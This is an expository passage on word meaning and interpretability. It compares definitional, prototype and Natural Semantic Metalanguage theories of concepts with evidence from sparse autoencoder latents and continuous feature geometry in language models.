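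The models did much worse on typicality. The test used the vectors a model assigns to words before it takes context into account. If these reflected typicality, the vector for *robin* should be closer to the one for *bird* than the vector for *penguin* is. For most models, this closeness had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings, while the attributes listed by Rosch's students predicted such ratings with correlations above 0.8. The vectors also encode spelling, grammar and much else that a student wouldn't list, which may obscure the attributes that matter for typicality.

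If so, an SAE should help, since it separates these things. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They placed each word in the sentence "This is a …" and listed the latents that were active on it. To measure the overlap between *robin* and *bird*, they divided the number of latents active on both words by the number active on either. In their main experiment, on Google's small model Gemma 3 270M, the correlation between overlap and human typicality was close to zero for most categories. The latents were also no better than the original activations at recovering category boundaries. Overlap instead followed the similarities already present in the network.

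This counts against the idea that SAEs make human category structure easy to identify. It is weaker evidence about the vehicle latent because Bolik and colleagues recorded only whether a latent was active, so a latent with activity 9 on the car and 2 on the train would have counted the same for both. And they compared each member with the name of its category, whereas Rosch and Mervis's score compares members with each other. A latent for the grammar of *bird* or the spelling of *robin* also affects the overlap as much as one for having wings.

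Neither study measured how strongly a single category latent responds to typical and atypical members, so the typicality prediction is still open. It would not be hard to test. Researchers could find the latent that best matches each of Rosch's categories, record how strongly it activates on each member in the same neutral sentences, and correlate those activations with human typicality ratings. They could do the same for odd numbers and geometric figures.

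If the latent's activity followed typicality for fruit but not for odd numbers, this would suggest that the network handles the two differently. If it followed typicality for both, the result would match what Armstrong and colleagues described, and researchers could follow them by asking the model whether 447 is odd. If the model answered firmly and correctly even though the latent was weak, this would suggest that the latent reflects how easily the network identifies a member of the category, not how it defines the category.

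Absorption could hide the effect, because a bird with its own latent may activate the general bird latent weakly or not at all. Penguins are atypical, but people write about them a lot, so they may be as likely as robins to have their own latent. Researchers would have to check how much of any activity missing from the general latent had been taken over by a more specific one.

### One latent or several?

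Evidence on the other predictions is better, but it needs to be compared with results for categories that have exact definitions. "Starts with S" is one such category, and the latent that Chanin and colleagues found for it still did not activate on *short*. So neither imperfect recall nor graded activity shows that a category lacks a definition.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at first letters again, in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter, and most were too broad. The one for *b*, for example, was also active on *getBean* and *listBox*. Zhang and colleagues think it tracks something like "the letter near the start", which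 is vaguer than the simple, exact rule "starts with b".

They also tested ten image classes and the star ratings, from one to five, of sentences from restaurant and shop reviews. They used F1 to score single latents and then groups of latents, counting an example as a member only if every latent in the group was active. With one kind of SAE, the best single latent for tench (a freshwater fish) scored 0.446, and a group of five scored 0.768. For one-star reviews, a group of three raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Overall, 13 of the 15 concepts did best with more than one latent.

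These scores, which appear to support categories spread over groups of latents, come from SAEs with a ReLU encoder. When Zhang and colleagues also considered TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best score of all for 12 of the 15 concepts. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, so the other latents help to exclude examples that don't belong. Whether a concept needs one latent or five therefore depends partly on the type of SAE.

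The groups also combine latents in a way that fits Katz and Fodor's account better than Wittgenstein's. A group requires every latent to be active, just as a definition requires every condition to hold. No such rule can work in the vehicle example. Requiring wheels and a motor includes the car, the scooter and the train, but excludes the bicycle and the motorboat and admits the vacuum cleaner. The gain for tench therefore suggests that the single latents were too broad, not that members of the category share different attributes.

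Researchers could test for family resemblance by using the same group of latents to predict category membership in two ways, first by requiring all the latents to be active and then by checking whether a weighted sum of their activations passes a threshold. If the weighted sum predicted membership clearly better, that would be evidence that the category has no common core, provided that the difference was smaller for well-defined categories.

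Zhang and colleagues also proved when a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept exactly. It can do so if a flat boundary separates all the members from all the non-members, as the score of 10 does for vehicles. The members don't need to share an attribute. A single latent could not pick out the category "has wheels or a motor, but not both", which includes the bicycle and the motorboat but excludes the car, which has both, and the sledge, which has neither. Measured by wheels and motor alone, the two members have the same midpoint as the two non-members, so no flat boundary can separate the pairs. Few everyday words seem to work like this, so family resemblance is a smaller problem for SAEs than it was for Katz.

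An SAE can learn many sensible categories without organizing them as a person would. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents in which one was active on most of the tokens that activated the other. When the broader latent was still fairly specific, 70% of the pairs matched a real category with one of its members, such as Reuters or CNN under news media. But the latents for the days of the week fell outside the latent for time.

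### One word with several senses

Katz and Fodor could have answered Wittgenstein by saying that *game*, like *bachelor*, has several senses, each with its own definition. An unmarried man, a graduate and a fur seal don't need to share a defining feature, because each is a *bachelor* in a different sense. In an SAE, the equivalent would be several narrow latents, one for board games, one for ball games and so on, that together cover the word *game*.

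Wittgenstein's reply about the thread also applies here. A researcher can always add such latents together and label the result "games", but the label then names a list the researcher made. To show that the network treats games as one category, the researcher would need to find something later in the network that responds to all of these latents in the same way.

Answering this question also requires latents that follow word senses rather than spellings. A latent that responds to both senses of *bank* does not represent a category of things, definable or not. To test whether different senses activate different latents, we can give a network pairs of sentences that use the same word in either the same sense or different senses. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues, based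 on words with several senses, revealed limitations in widely used types of SAE.

However, the problem may come from the model the SAE was trained on rather than from the SAE. Grandien and colleagues trace the latent that joined swimming pools with billiard tables to CLIP, which places pictures close together when the same word describes them, in this case "pool". The general latent accurately reflected this grouping, and the same SAE also had separate latents for swimming pools and for billiards.

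## How does the Natural Semantic Metalanguage defend definitions?

Anna Wierzbicka, the linguist who objected to defining kin terms through "lineality", thinks she can say what all games have in common, which Wittgenstein doubted anyone could do. She thinks the same method can define every word in every language except a few dozen. She and the linguist Cliff Goddard have developed this method since the 1980s as the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM). They keep the idea that word meanings are built from a fixed stock of parts, but without markers, trees and plus signs.

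### From fourteen primes to sixty-five

An NSM analyst explains a word in simpler words, then explains those in still simpler words, until reaching words that nobody can explain without going in a circle. Goddard (2002) argues in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages* that if this works, every language must contain a core of such words. These words express semantic primes, such as I, SOMEONE, THINK, WANT, GOOD, BECAUSE and NOT, and a definition written in them is called an explication. The capitals stand for the meanings, which Polish or Malay words should express as well as English words do.

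Wierzbicka has always worked from a published list of primes, whereas Katz expected theorists to identify the simple markers as they went along. Her first list, in 1972, had 14 primes, though Goddard (1998), in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives*, counts 13. The list grew to about 60 in the 1990s and reached 65 in 2014. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, considers it complete. Eleven of the original 14 are still on it, and the only change since 2014 is that MINE, as in "it is mine", has replaced HAVE.

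If decomposition reaches smallest parts, we would expect the list of primes to grow and then stop growing. The fact that it stopped is weak evidence of this, because the linguists who declared the list complete also decide whether it needs another prime.

Goddard accepts that nobody can prove a meaning indefinable. We can only report that every attempt to define it has failed. He defines ON, which might look like a prime, by saying that one thing is on another if it touches the other somewhere and, because of this, can stay in the same place for some time. This definition covers a cup on a table, a fly on a ceiling and a key on a chain.

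The primes also have a grammar. SAY can take an addressee, and WANT and KNOW can take a whole clause, as in "I want this to happen". For complicated words, analysts may also use semantic molecules, described in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025). A molecule is a non-prime word simpler than the word it helps to explain, and ideally the analyst has already explained the molecule in primes. Wierzbicka's sketch of *chair*, for example, mentions sitting and compares parts of the chair to a person's legs and back.

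Wierzbicka thinks a good explication leaves no part of a word's meaning unexplained. If she is right, an explication of *horse* should specify what makes something a horse without using a word like *equine*.

### "Lie" and "happy", line by line

Goddard gives this explication of *X lied to Y*:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| X said something to person Y | Someone who leaves the lights on to fool burglars has not lied |
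| X knew it was not true | Excludes honest mistakes |
| X said it because X wanted Y to think it was true | Excludes jokes and novels |
| people think it is bad if someone does this | Gives people's general attitude, which need not fit every case |

The last line helps explain why some lies are better examples than others, a pattern Linda Coleman and Paul Kay demonstrated in 1981. A guest who praises an awful dinner meets the first three conditions, but few people would blame the guest, so the praise is a poor example of a lie.

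The explication is also definite enough for particular cases to count against it. Suppose Ann believes the last train has gone but tells Bob it is still coming, to make him wait in the cold. By chance, the train is still coming. Because her statement was true, Ann did not *know* it was untrue, so by the second line she did not lie. Many people would say she did. Replacing KNOW with THINK would count her statement as a lie.

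*X was happy* is more complicated, because most of its explication is not about X:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| X felt something because X thought something | Separates happiness from feelings such as cold |
| Sometimes a person thinks something like this: | Begins a typical case, which could be anyone's |
| some very good things happened to me | The person's first thought |
| I wanted things like this to happen | The good things were welcome |
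| I don't want other things now | The person is content |
| When this person thinks this, this person feels something good | Gives the typical feeling |
| X felt something like this | Compares X's feeling with it |
| because X thought something like this | Compares X's thoughts too |

The five lines from "Sometimes" to "something good" describe a prototype, and the last two connect X to it by likeness, so X doesn't have to think exactly these thoughts. Goddard can define other emotions the same way by changing the typical thoughts. For *envious*, the typical thoughts are that something good happened to someone else and not to me, that this is bad, and that I want such things to happen to me.

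Wierzbicka's definition of *cabbage* uses a similar device, which also answers Putnam's point about green lemons. The definition allows for reddish cabbages, but adds that people who imagine a cabbage imagine a greenish one. A red cabbage does not contradict the definition, because it treats greenness as part of how people think of cabbages.

The explication relies heavily on LIKE but doesn't specify how similar X's feeling must be. Goddard accepts this and regards some primes as inherently vague. This vagueness lets an explication fit the graded ratings that Rosch and Mervis collected, which a list of necessary conditions does not explain, but it also makes the definition harder to refute.

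### A definition of "game"

Wierzbicka answers Wittgenstein with a seven-part definition of "game". A game is something people do, for some time, for pleasure. While they play, they suspend ordinary reality and want things that would not otherwise matter to them, such as getting a ball into a hole. They have clear goals, they know what the rules allow, and they don't know how events will turn out.

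All the activities below are things people do for some time, so the table leaves out that part of the definition and tests only four of the others. The judgements are this report's own, and some are debatable.

| | Pleasure | Goal | Rules | Unknown outcome | Called a game in English? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | + | + | + | + | Yes |
| Child throwing a ball at a wall | + | ? | − | + | Perhaps not |
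| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | + | − | + | − | Yes |
| Professional tennis match | ? | + | + | + | Yes |
| Crossword | + | + | + | + | Usually not |

Patience is not a counterexample, because the definition doesn't require an opponent. Wierzbicka can answer the case of the child with the ball by saying that the child is playing but not playing a game. Wittgenstein wrote in German, and she can say that *Spiel* needs its own explication because it covers both games and play. The encyclopedia entry *game definition* notes that languages differ in where they draw the boundaries around children's play.

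She can handle professional tennis by treating pleasure the way she treats badness in *lie*, as something true of the activity in general but not of every player. The philosopher Bernard Suits left pleasure out of his definition, in which players pursue a goal using only the means the rules permit, even though easier means exist. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole.

Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder to fit the definition, because everyone knows how it ends and nobody is trying to achieve anything. Wierzbicka could give *game* a second sense to cover it, or say that some games are only *like* the typical ones. But the second reply concedes much of what Wittgenstein said about overlapping likenesses. A crossword seems to meet every condition, but most people call it a puzzle rather than a game.

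Verena Haser tested the same definition in a 2006 working paper. According to the abstract on the NSM Approach website, she considered many NSM definitions unrivalled but doubted some applications of the method and some arguments for it. Her questions draw on Wittgenstein and philosophers he influenced.

The definition is better than Wittgenstein's readers might expect. It covers most of his cases, including the one without an opponent, and its failures are in borderline cases. But it doesn't refute him, because he thought the common core would disappear in those cases.

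### Objections to other theories

Goddard complains that many critics of primitives attack theories unlike his. The psychologist Susan Carey pointed out in 1982 that many proposed components are too abstract for children to use in learning words. The linguist Manfred Bierwisch, for instance, had analysed words such as *long* and *thick* with components called "primary", "secondary" and "tertiary". Melissa Bowerman, who studied how children learn language, raised a related problem with the component "support". In English, support can come from any direction, but the nearest German verb, *stützen*, covers only support from below. If the component has neither the English meaning nor the German one, it is unclear what it means.

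Goddard agrees with both of them about such components, but replies that NSM primes are the meanings of ordinary words such as BIG and INSIDE, which young children generally use early. The charge that markers only translate words into another language is not a problem for NSM either, because its explications are meant to be translations into words people already understand.

Critics also cited experiments. In 1975 Fodor and colleagues reported that words with complex definitions took no extra time to understand, and some psychologists concluded that people do not build word meanings out of parts. Goddard answers that NSM does not require anyone to take words apart while listening. He cites Leibniz, who compared reasoning in words to playing the piano partly by habit. Goddard thinks NSM does predict that sentences made only of primes should be very easy to understand, but he knew of no experiment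 that had tested this.

Goddard disputes a second experiment on different grounds. If *Pete broke the window* means "Pete caused the window to break", the window is the subject of a hidden clause. People should then feel that Pete and the window are less closely related than the subject and object of *bite*. In 1980 Fodor and colleagues found no such difference, and took this as evidence against definitions. Goddard attributes this result to the definition they used. In his explication, Pete did something to the window, because of this something happened to it, and after this it was not one thing any more. The window is an object in the first clause, as it would be with *bite*.

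Goddard also says what would count against NSM. A prime fails if somebody defines it without circularity or finds a language that cannot express it. The whole system would be in doubt if many primes failed, or if there were several sets of primes and no grounds for choosing between them. Burling had raised this last problem for kinship components.

### Who needs simpler words?

In *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, the linguist Nick Riemer (2006) argues that a good explanation needs words the listener already knows, even if they are no simpler than the word being explained. He imagines a Georgian chemist with hardly any English explaining the Georgian word for water. She offers the formula H₂O, and her English listener understands, though the formula is surely no simpler than *water*. An NSM linguist can reply that everyone knows the primes because they are innate. Riemer answers that anyone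 who makes prior knowledge the test doesn't need a universal set of simplest meanings.

He also doubts that NSM linguists can specify the meanings they call primes. They can't define MOVE, so they point to a sample sentence, *This person can't move*. But the sentence could describe someone who is paralysed, someone who can't change homes or someone who can't change their mind. Excluding the last two requires an explanation in more complex words, which the theory forbids.

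Riemer's objection to the substitution test is more serious. An explication passes if it can replace the word without adding or losing meaning. To judge this, the linguist needs an accurate description of the word's meaning, which is what the explication was supposed to supply. In practice the linguist relies on intuition. Wierzbicka's explication of the Japanese word *amae*, a kind of trusting dependence, started from English glosses such as "act spoilt" and "take advantage of", and Riemer points out that the same glosses could have led to a different explication.

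Riemer does not think any semantic theory can avoid intuition, so his argument mostly counts against NSM's claim to be more rigorous than its rivals. Intuitions can still expose a bad explication, as in the case of Ann and the train, but they are less useful for choosing between two good ones.

### Does every language have a word for WANT?

Testing primes across languages depends less on intuition, but one word can express two primes. In Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language, the verb *kulini* means both "think" and "hear". Goddard replies that the verb has two senses with different grammar. For example, only the "think" sense can introduce a quoted thought with a phrase meaning "like this".

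Riemer objects that NSM linguists apply this rule only when it suits them. *The doctor advised Bill to have complete rest* and *The doctor advised complete rest* use different constructions, but Wierzbicka gives *advise* a single meaning. KNOW appears in five constructions in her explications but still counts as one prime. Unless the rule is fixed in advance, a defender can propose a second sense whenever a language seems to lack a prime.

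The dispute over WANT is about the same issue. In 2008 the linguist Olesya Khanina compared words for wanting across languages and concluded that WANT is not a universal prime. Goddard and Wierzbicka (2010), in *‘Want’ is a lexical and conceptual universal*, replied that she had decided in advance not to recognise separate senses and had misunderstood what it takes for a word to express a prime.

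PART is the most disputed prime. David Nash and David Wilkins deny that Warlpiri, another Australian language, has a word for it. Wierzbicka answers that Warlpiri speakers can say that a body "has" a head, arms, legs and many other "things", and that in this context "things" can only mean parts. She now calls the prime HAVE PARTS.

Other linguists accept part of the theory. Ken Hale believed in universal concepts but doubted that every language has words for them. Nicholas Evans thinks languages may share a core of primes and differ in the rest. If he is right, NSM would not have a complete alphabet of thought, but many of its explications would still hold. The research group's own summary, NSM Approach's *NSM in a nutshell*, is also cautious, claiming that "most (possibly all)" languages have words or other expressions for the primes.

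### Testing latents as NSM tests primes

The published literature doesn't offer a standard set of NSM-style tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but each test has a natural equivalent:

| Claim | Test for a prime or explication | Equivalent for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is lost | Replace the word with its explication | Replace an activation with its reconstruction and compare the network's outputs |
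| The part is universal | Look for an expression in other languages | Check whether the same latent is active on translations |
| The part is indivisible | Try to define it without circularity | Try to rebuild its direction from other latents |

Some of Riemer's criticism does not apply to the substitution test, because researchers can compare a network's outputs, as Bricken and colleagues did, without first describing what the activation means. But Riemer also points out that two things can be interchangeable for one purpose and still differ. A reconstruction could preserve the network's prediction of the next word but lose information the network needs ten words later.

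The translation test has to allow for latents that should fail it. The "Byzantine Empire" latent passes in English, French and Spanish. The latent for things ending in "it" would presumably fail because it tracks English spelling, which is not a defect. The comparison can also include latents that match across models. The meta-SAE that decomposed "Einstein" already tests indivisibility.

### Sixty-five parts or millions

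In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on one of its models, over half a million times the number of semantic primes in NSM. This does not mean that Wierzbicka's list is too short, because a dictionary of latents also has to cover spelling, names and facts, which NSM leaves out of word meaning.

NSM can also order and repeat its parts. There are about 180 billion ways to choose ten different primes out of 65, but more than a quintillion sequences of ten, although most of them make no sense. An SAE only adds directions, so order makes no difference. THINK occurs four times in the explication of *happy*, where it introduces the typical person's thoughts and then X's. Adding the THINK direction four times would just make it four times as strong.

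For the same reason, researchers could not test NSM by training an SAE with 65 latents. Sums of 65 fixed directions span at most 65 dimensions, far fewer than a language model's activations have. The primes could still be 65 of the many thousands of latents in a larger SAE.

Wierzbicka and Goddard defended primitives by no longer treating a word's meaning as an unordered bundle of them, but dictionary learning still uses unordered bundles of features. Their success with definitions therefore gives little support to the idea that a sum of features alone can express a word's meaning. It does suggest that a small set of primitives might be enough if something else in the network recorded how they combine.

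### Language models as lexicographers

An expert may need weeks or months to write one explication. Baartmans and colleagues trained two small language models, which they call DeepNSM, to write explications from a few example sentences. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced over 440,000 candidates, and the researchers trained the models on about 43,000 of the best.

They scored the candidates in two ways. The legality score is 10 × (primes − molecules) ÷ total words, where a molecule is any word that is neither a prime nor a common grammatical word. The substitution score comes from three other language models, which try to guess a hidden word in an ambiguous passage. An explication scores well if it makes the word easier to guess, if removing its last lines makes guessing harder, and if the models do not depend on the rest of the passage. The overall score is twice the sum of these two, or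 zero if the explication contains the word itself. These are some of the results for 149 test words:

| Source | Words that are primes | Legality | Substitution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions | 8% | −4.7 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 4.6 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| DeepNSM, larger model | 64% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 24.6 |

DeepNSM has the best overall score, but the researchers also used that score to choose its training examples. In a blind ranking, which is more independent, one of the two DeepNSM models came first 46% of the time and GPT-4o 28%. GPT-4o's explication of *rough*, for instance, read more like an explication of *pointy*. The general models in the comparison are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

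Ordinary dictionary definitions did much better on substitution. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because the definitions use few primes and often contain the word itself. But only 10% contained it, and even if all of those had scored the maximum of 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, well above DeepNSM's 7.3. A better explanation, from Riemer's argument, is that the models doing the guessing had already learned the dictionary's words, so those words helped them more than simpler ones did.

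The explications did better in translation. Baartmans and colleagues translated texts from English into five languages with little translation data and back, then measured how much of the wording survived. For Kinyarwanda, spoken in Rwanda, the larger DeepNSM model scored 55.6 and dictionary definitions scored 35.1. Simple wording may explain much of the difference. An untrained Llama model used primes for only 44% of its words but still scored 50.8, and it beat DeepNSM in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

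Explications might also help with labelling latents. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) warns that descriptions in ordinary language are vague and depend on context, and suggests having models write them in a restricted part of the language or in a programming language. NSM is one such restricted language. It would suit a latent for envy better than one for the Byzantine Empire, which would need a long explication and many molecules.

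### Are the primes inside the models?

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered NSM primes from the internal workings of four language models with roughly one to nine billion parameters. In one model, adjusting the activations along a direction based on a prime controlled emotion about three times as strongly, and about twice as selectively, as adjusting them along the best direction based on appraisals, the judgements about a situation that some psychologists use to explain emotion. The model treated an explication in primes as interchangeable with the emotion it described.

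This is encouraging for NSM, but a direction that researchers can recover and use is not necessarily a smallest unit of meaning. GOOD and BAD would probably affect emotions in any theory, since most emotions are pleasant or unpleasant. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes emotions with only two dimensions, pleasantness and intensity. Positions along these dimensions correlated with people's ratings of 44,000 words and phrases. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

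If all three descriptions worked equally well, NSM would have several viable sets and no way to choose among them, a problem Goddard himself named. But the descriptions may be compatible. According to his reply about listening, people can use *happy* as a whole even though they can define it, and a network could do the same.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined how similarly a translation model represents 101 basic concepts across languages. Nouns for people averaged 0.77 and natural phenomena 0.72, while pronouns and pointing words such as *this* averaged only 0.45. NSM might lead us to expect the opposite order, since I, YOU and THIS are primes, whereas Goddard says that some languages have no exact equivalent of *sun*. However, pronouns also carry a lot of grammar that differs between languages, and NSM claims only that one sense of each word is universal.

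Researchers could search SAE latents to separate that sense from the rest. They would collect NSM's sample sentences for each prime in many languages, along with sentences that use the same word in another sense, such as *Her words moved me*, and look for latents that are active on the first set but not the second. They would also need to repeat this with equally common words that are not primes, such as *sun* and *hand*, because common words may have shared latents whatever they mean.

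They could then try to rebuild the direction of a "happy" latent from the latents for the primes in its explication, and again from the same number of control latents. If the primes did better for *happy* and for many other words, that would be evidence for NSM that doesn't depend on a linguist's intuition. They could also give the model the explication of *happy* with its words in random order. If the model still treated it as equivalent to *happy*, its response would depend on the bundle of primes and not on the grammar that is supposed to make an explication a text.

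## Are some concepts continuous, so that no list of features fits them?

Markers and semantic primes are separate units, so a definition either contains one or doesn't. But width, temperature and colour vary continuously. In 1973 the linguist William Labov measured how such variation affects people's use of the word *cup*.

### Cups, bowls and mashed potatoes

Labov showed people line drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. In one series the vessels became steadily wider. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Cognitive Linguistics*, everyone called the narrowest vessel a cup. Fewer people said *cup* as the vessels widened, with a steep drop at the fourth and fifth, where more people began to say *bowl*. Labov then asked people to imagine the same vessels holding coffee, mashed potatoes or cut flowers. With the potatoes, half of the people called the third vessel a bowl,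 although its shape had not changed.

An analyst could add the component WIDE to *bowl*, but would then have to say how wide, and the answer depends on what is in the vessel. Labov kept yes-or-no features but used them differently. In the definition that Jurafsky and Matsumoto (2017), in *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning*, reproduce, r is the difference between 1 and the vessel's ratio of width to depth. Up to a limit r_b, people always say *cup*. A handle, a saucer and use for hot liquids each raise that limit. Beyond it, the probability falls steadily, reaching zero at r_t:

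probability of "cup" = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

As an invented example, suppose that a vessel is 1.6 times as wide as it is deep, so r is 0.6, and that r_t is 1.2. If the vessel holds coffee and r_b is 0.4, the probability is 0.75. Potatoes are not a hot liquid, so they lower r_b, perhaps to 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.6. To reproduce this with components alone, the analyst would have to divide width into many narrow bands and describe every combination of band and context.

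Labov's percentages are shares of people, so the curve would look the same if each person had a sharp boundary in a different place. But the students in *Natural categories* often changed their answers about borderline items, which suggests that individuals waver too. Even a sharp boundary would have to move when people imagined the container holding mashed potatoes.

### Colours as regions

English has 11 basic colour terms, while the language of the Dani people of western New Guinea has only two. Eleanor Rosch taught Dani speakers new names for 16 colours, eight of which were focal colours, the best examples of terms such as *red*. Learners made an average of 7.3 errors on each focal colour and 9.9 on each of the others before their first perfect run. Rosch took this as evidence that some colours stand out even for people who have no word for them.

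The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a general theory from cases like this in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He treats a concept such as RED as a region in a space whose dimensions include hue and brightness, with a central point as its prototype. He expects these regions to be convex, meaning that any shade between two reds is also red. If each shade belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype, the space divides into convex regions with flat boundaries.

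Neither theory was about neural networks, so their implications for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are inferred. SAEs can handle Labov's moving boundary without much difficulty. Suppose a network has one direction for how much wider than deep a vessel is, and others for its handle, its saucer and hot liquid. A vessel is definitely a cup if its extra width is less than the total the other features allow. This condition defines a flat boundary, which a single latent can represent, just as one latent could pick out the vehicles.

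Concepts in the middle of a scale are harder for a single latent to pick out. *Chilly* lies between *cold* and *nice*. If the network represents temperature along a straight line, any latent that is active on chilly weather must also be active on everything colder or on everything warmer. The network can avoid this by bending the line into an arc. Every point on an arc is the furthest point in some direction, so a latent with that direction and a suitable bias can respond to chilly weather alone. But covering the whole arc this way takes many latents.

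### Covering a circle with directions

Hue runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Suppose a network represents hue as a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle. A hue halfway between two neighbouring directions is 180°/n from each. If only one latent can be active, the closest reconstruction of this hue has an error of sin(180°/n).

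If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every hue exactly. But the usual sparsity penalty depends on the total strength of the active latents, and with n evenly spaced directions, a hue halfway between two neighboring directions needs a total strength of 1/cos(180°/n).

| Latents around the circle | Largest error, one active | Largest total strength, two active |
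|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.414 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.110 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.035 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 |

The SAE can always reduce its error by adding latents. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general lower bound on how many it needs. If a feature fills d dimensions and only k latents can be active at once, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/error) raised to the power (d − k)/k. With one active latent, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many latents for a circle and about a hundred times as many for a feature that fills three dimensions.

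They also prove that adding a suitable direction lowers the average loss even when the existing directions can already reconstruct everything, as long as the penalty is not too heavy. This result applies to the usual penalty on strengths but not to TopK SAEs.

We should therefore expect an SAE to cover a continuous concept with many narrow latents, each active on one stretch of it, and a larger dictionary to divide it into shorter stretches. Someone who only counted latents might mistake this for Bolinger's endless decomposition, although the network has a single feature. But if the network only uses seven points on a circle, seven latents can reconstruct them all exactly, and a larger dictionary would have nothing left to split. So we also need to know whether networks use the points in between.

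### Very late on Monday

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that cannot be broken down into simpler ones. They counted a feature as reducible if it has parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

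Engels and colleagues tested whether networks use the circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 about days and 143 about months. GPT-2 solved only 8 about days and 10 about months, so a network can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

The researchers then changed the activation at the word for the starting day. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. When they tried positions in the plane that no day occupies, the angle determined Mistral's answer, which suggests that the plane divides into wedges, rather like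 Gärdenfors's colour regions.

The seven days sit at separate points, which alone doesn't show that the feature is continuous. But the phrase "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday, so the network does use positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

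### Naming temperatures

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these shapes, which they call manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sets of sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a temperature (150 values), an age (99) or a colour code (about 900). Similar values produced neighbouring activations, which often lay along curves. The activations for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl. Bhalla and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found circles for periodic concepts and lines for open-ended numbers.

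One of their experiments resembles Labov's. They took a sentence about the weather, moved its activation along the temperature curve and recorded the probability that the model's next word would be *freezing*, *cold*, *chilly*, *nice*, *warm*, *hot* or *burning*. The probabilities changed smoothly. Because they all came from a single model, the gradual change could not be the result of averaging speakers with different boundaries. Researchers could also vary the context, as Labov did, by repeating the experiment with bath water or coffee to see whether the boundary between *warm* and *hot* moves.

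Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. If the SAE treated a circle as a unit, two or three latents would be enough. As predicted, individual latents were active on limited, overlapping stretches of the shape.

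The overlap was greater than efficient coverage requires. In a test with 48 known shapes, SAEs recovered the shapes best with about four active latents. Allowing more active latents had kept the letter "a" from splitting in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, but here it made several latents respond redundantly to the same point. A concept can also be spread across many latents. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents that respond to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activity.

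Years did not quite fit the prediction. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. This is more like a componential table than a row of latents that each cover a narrow stretch of years, since ten digits and ten decades can distinguish 100 years. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so *1987* ends in the token "7", and some of the last-digit latents may just track that token.

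Continuous shapes might also explain why different SAEs learn different latents. A circle, for example, can be divided in many ways, none more correct than the others. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the directions of their latents matched poorly, but the latents' activity on a given shape matched well. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents spanned a stable space. However, the labels of those latents often mentioned substrings, which are not obviously continuous, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

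### Can a circle be linear?

Lee and colleagues counted the circle of days as evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replies that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. He concedes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He now means only the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature change its intensity but not its meaning.

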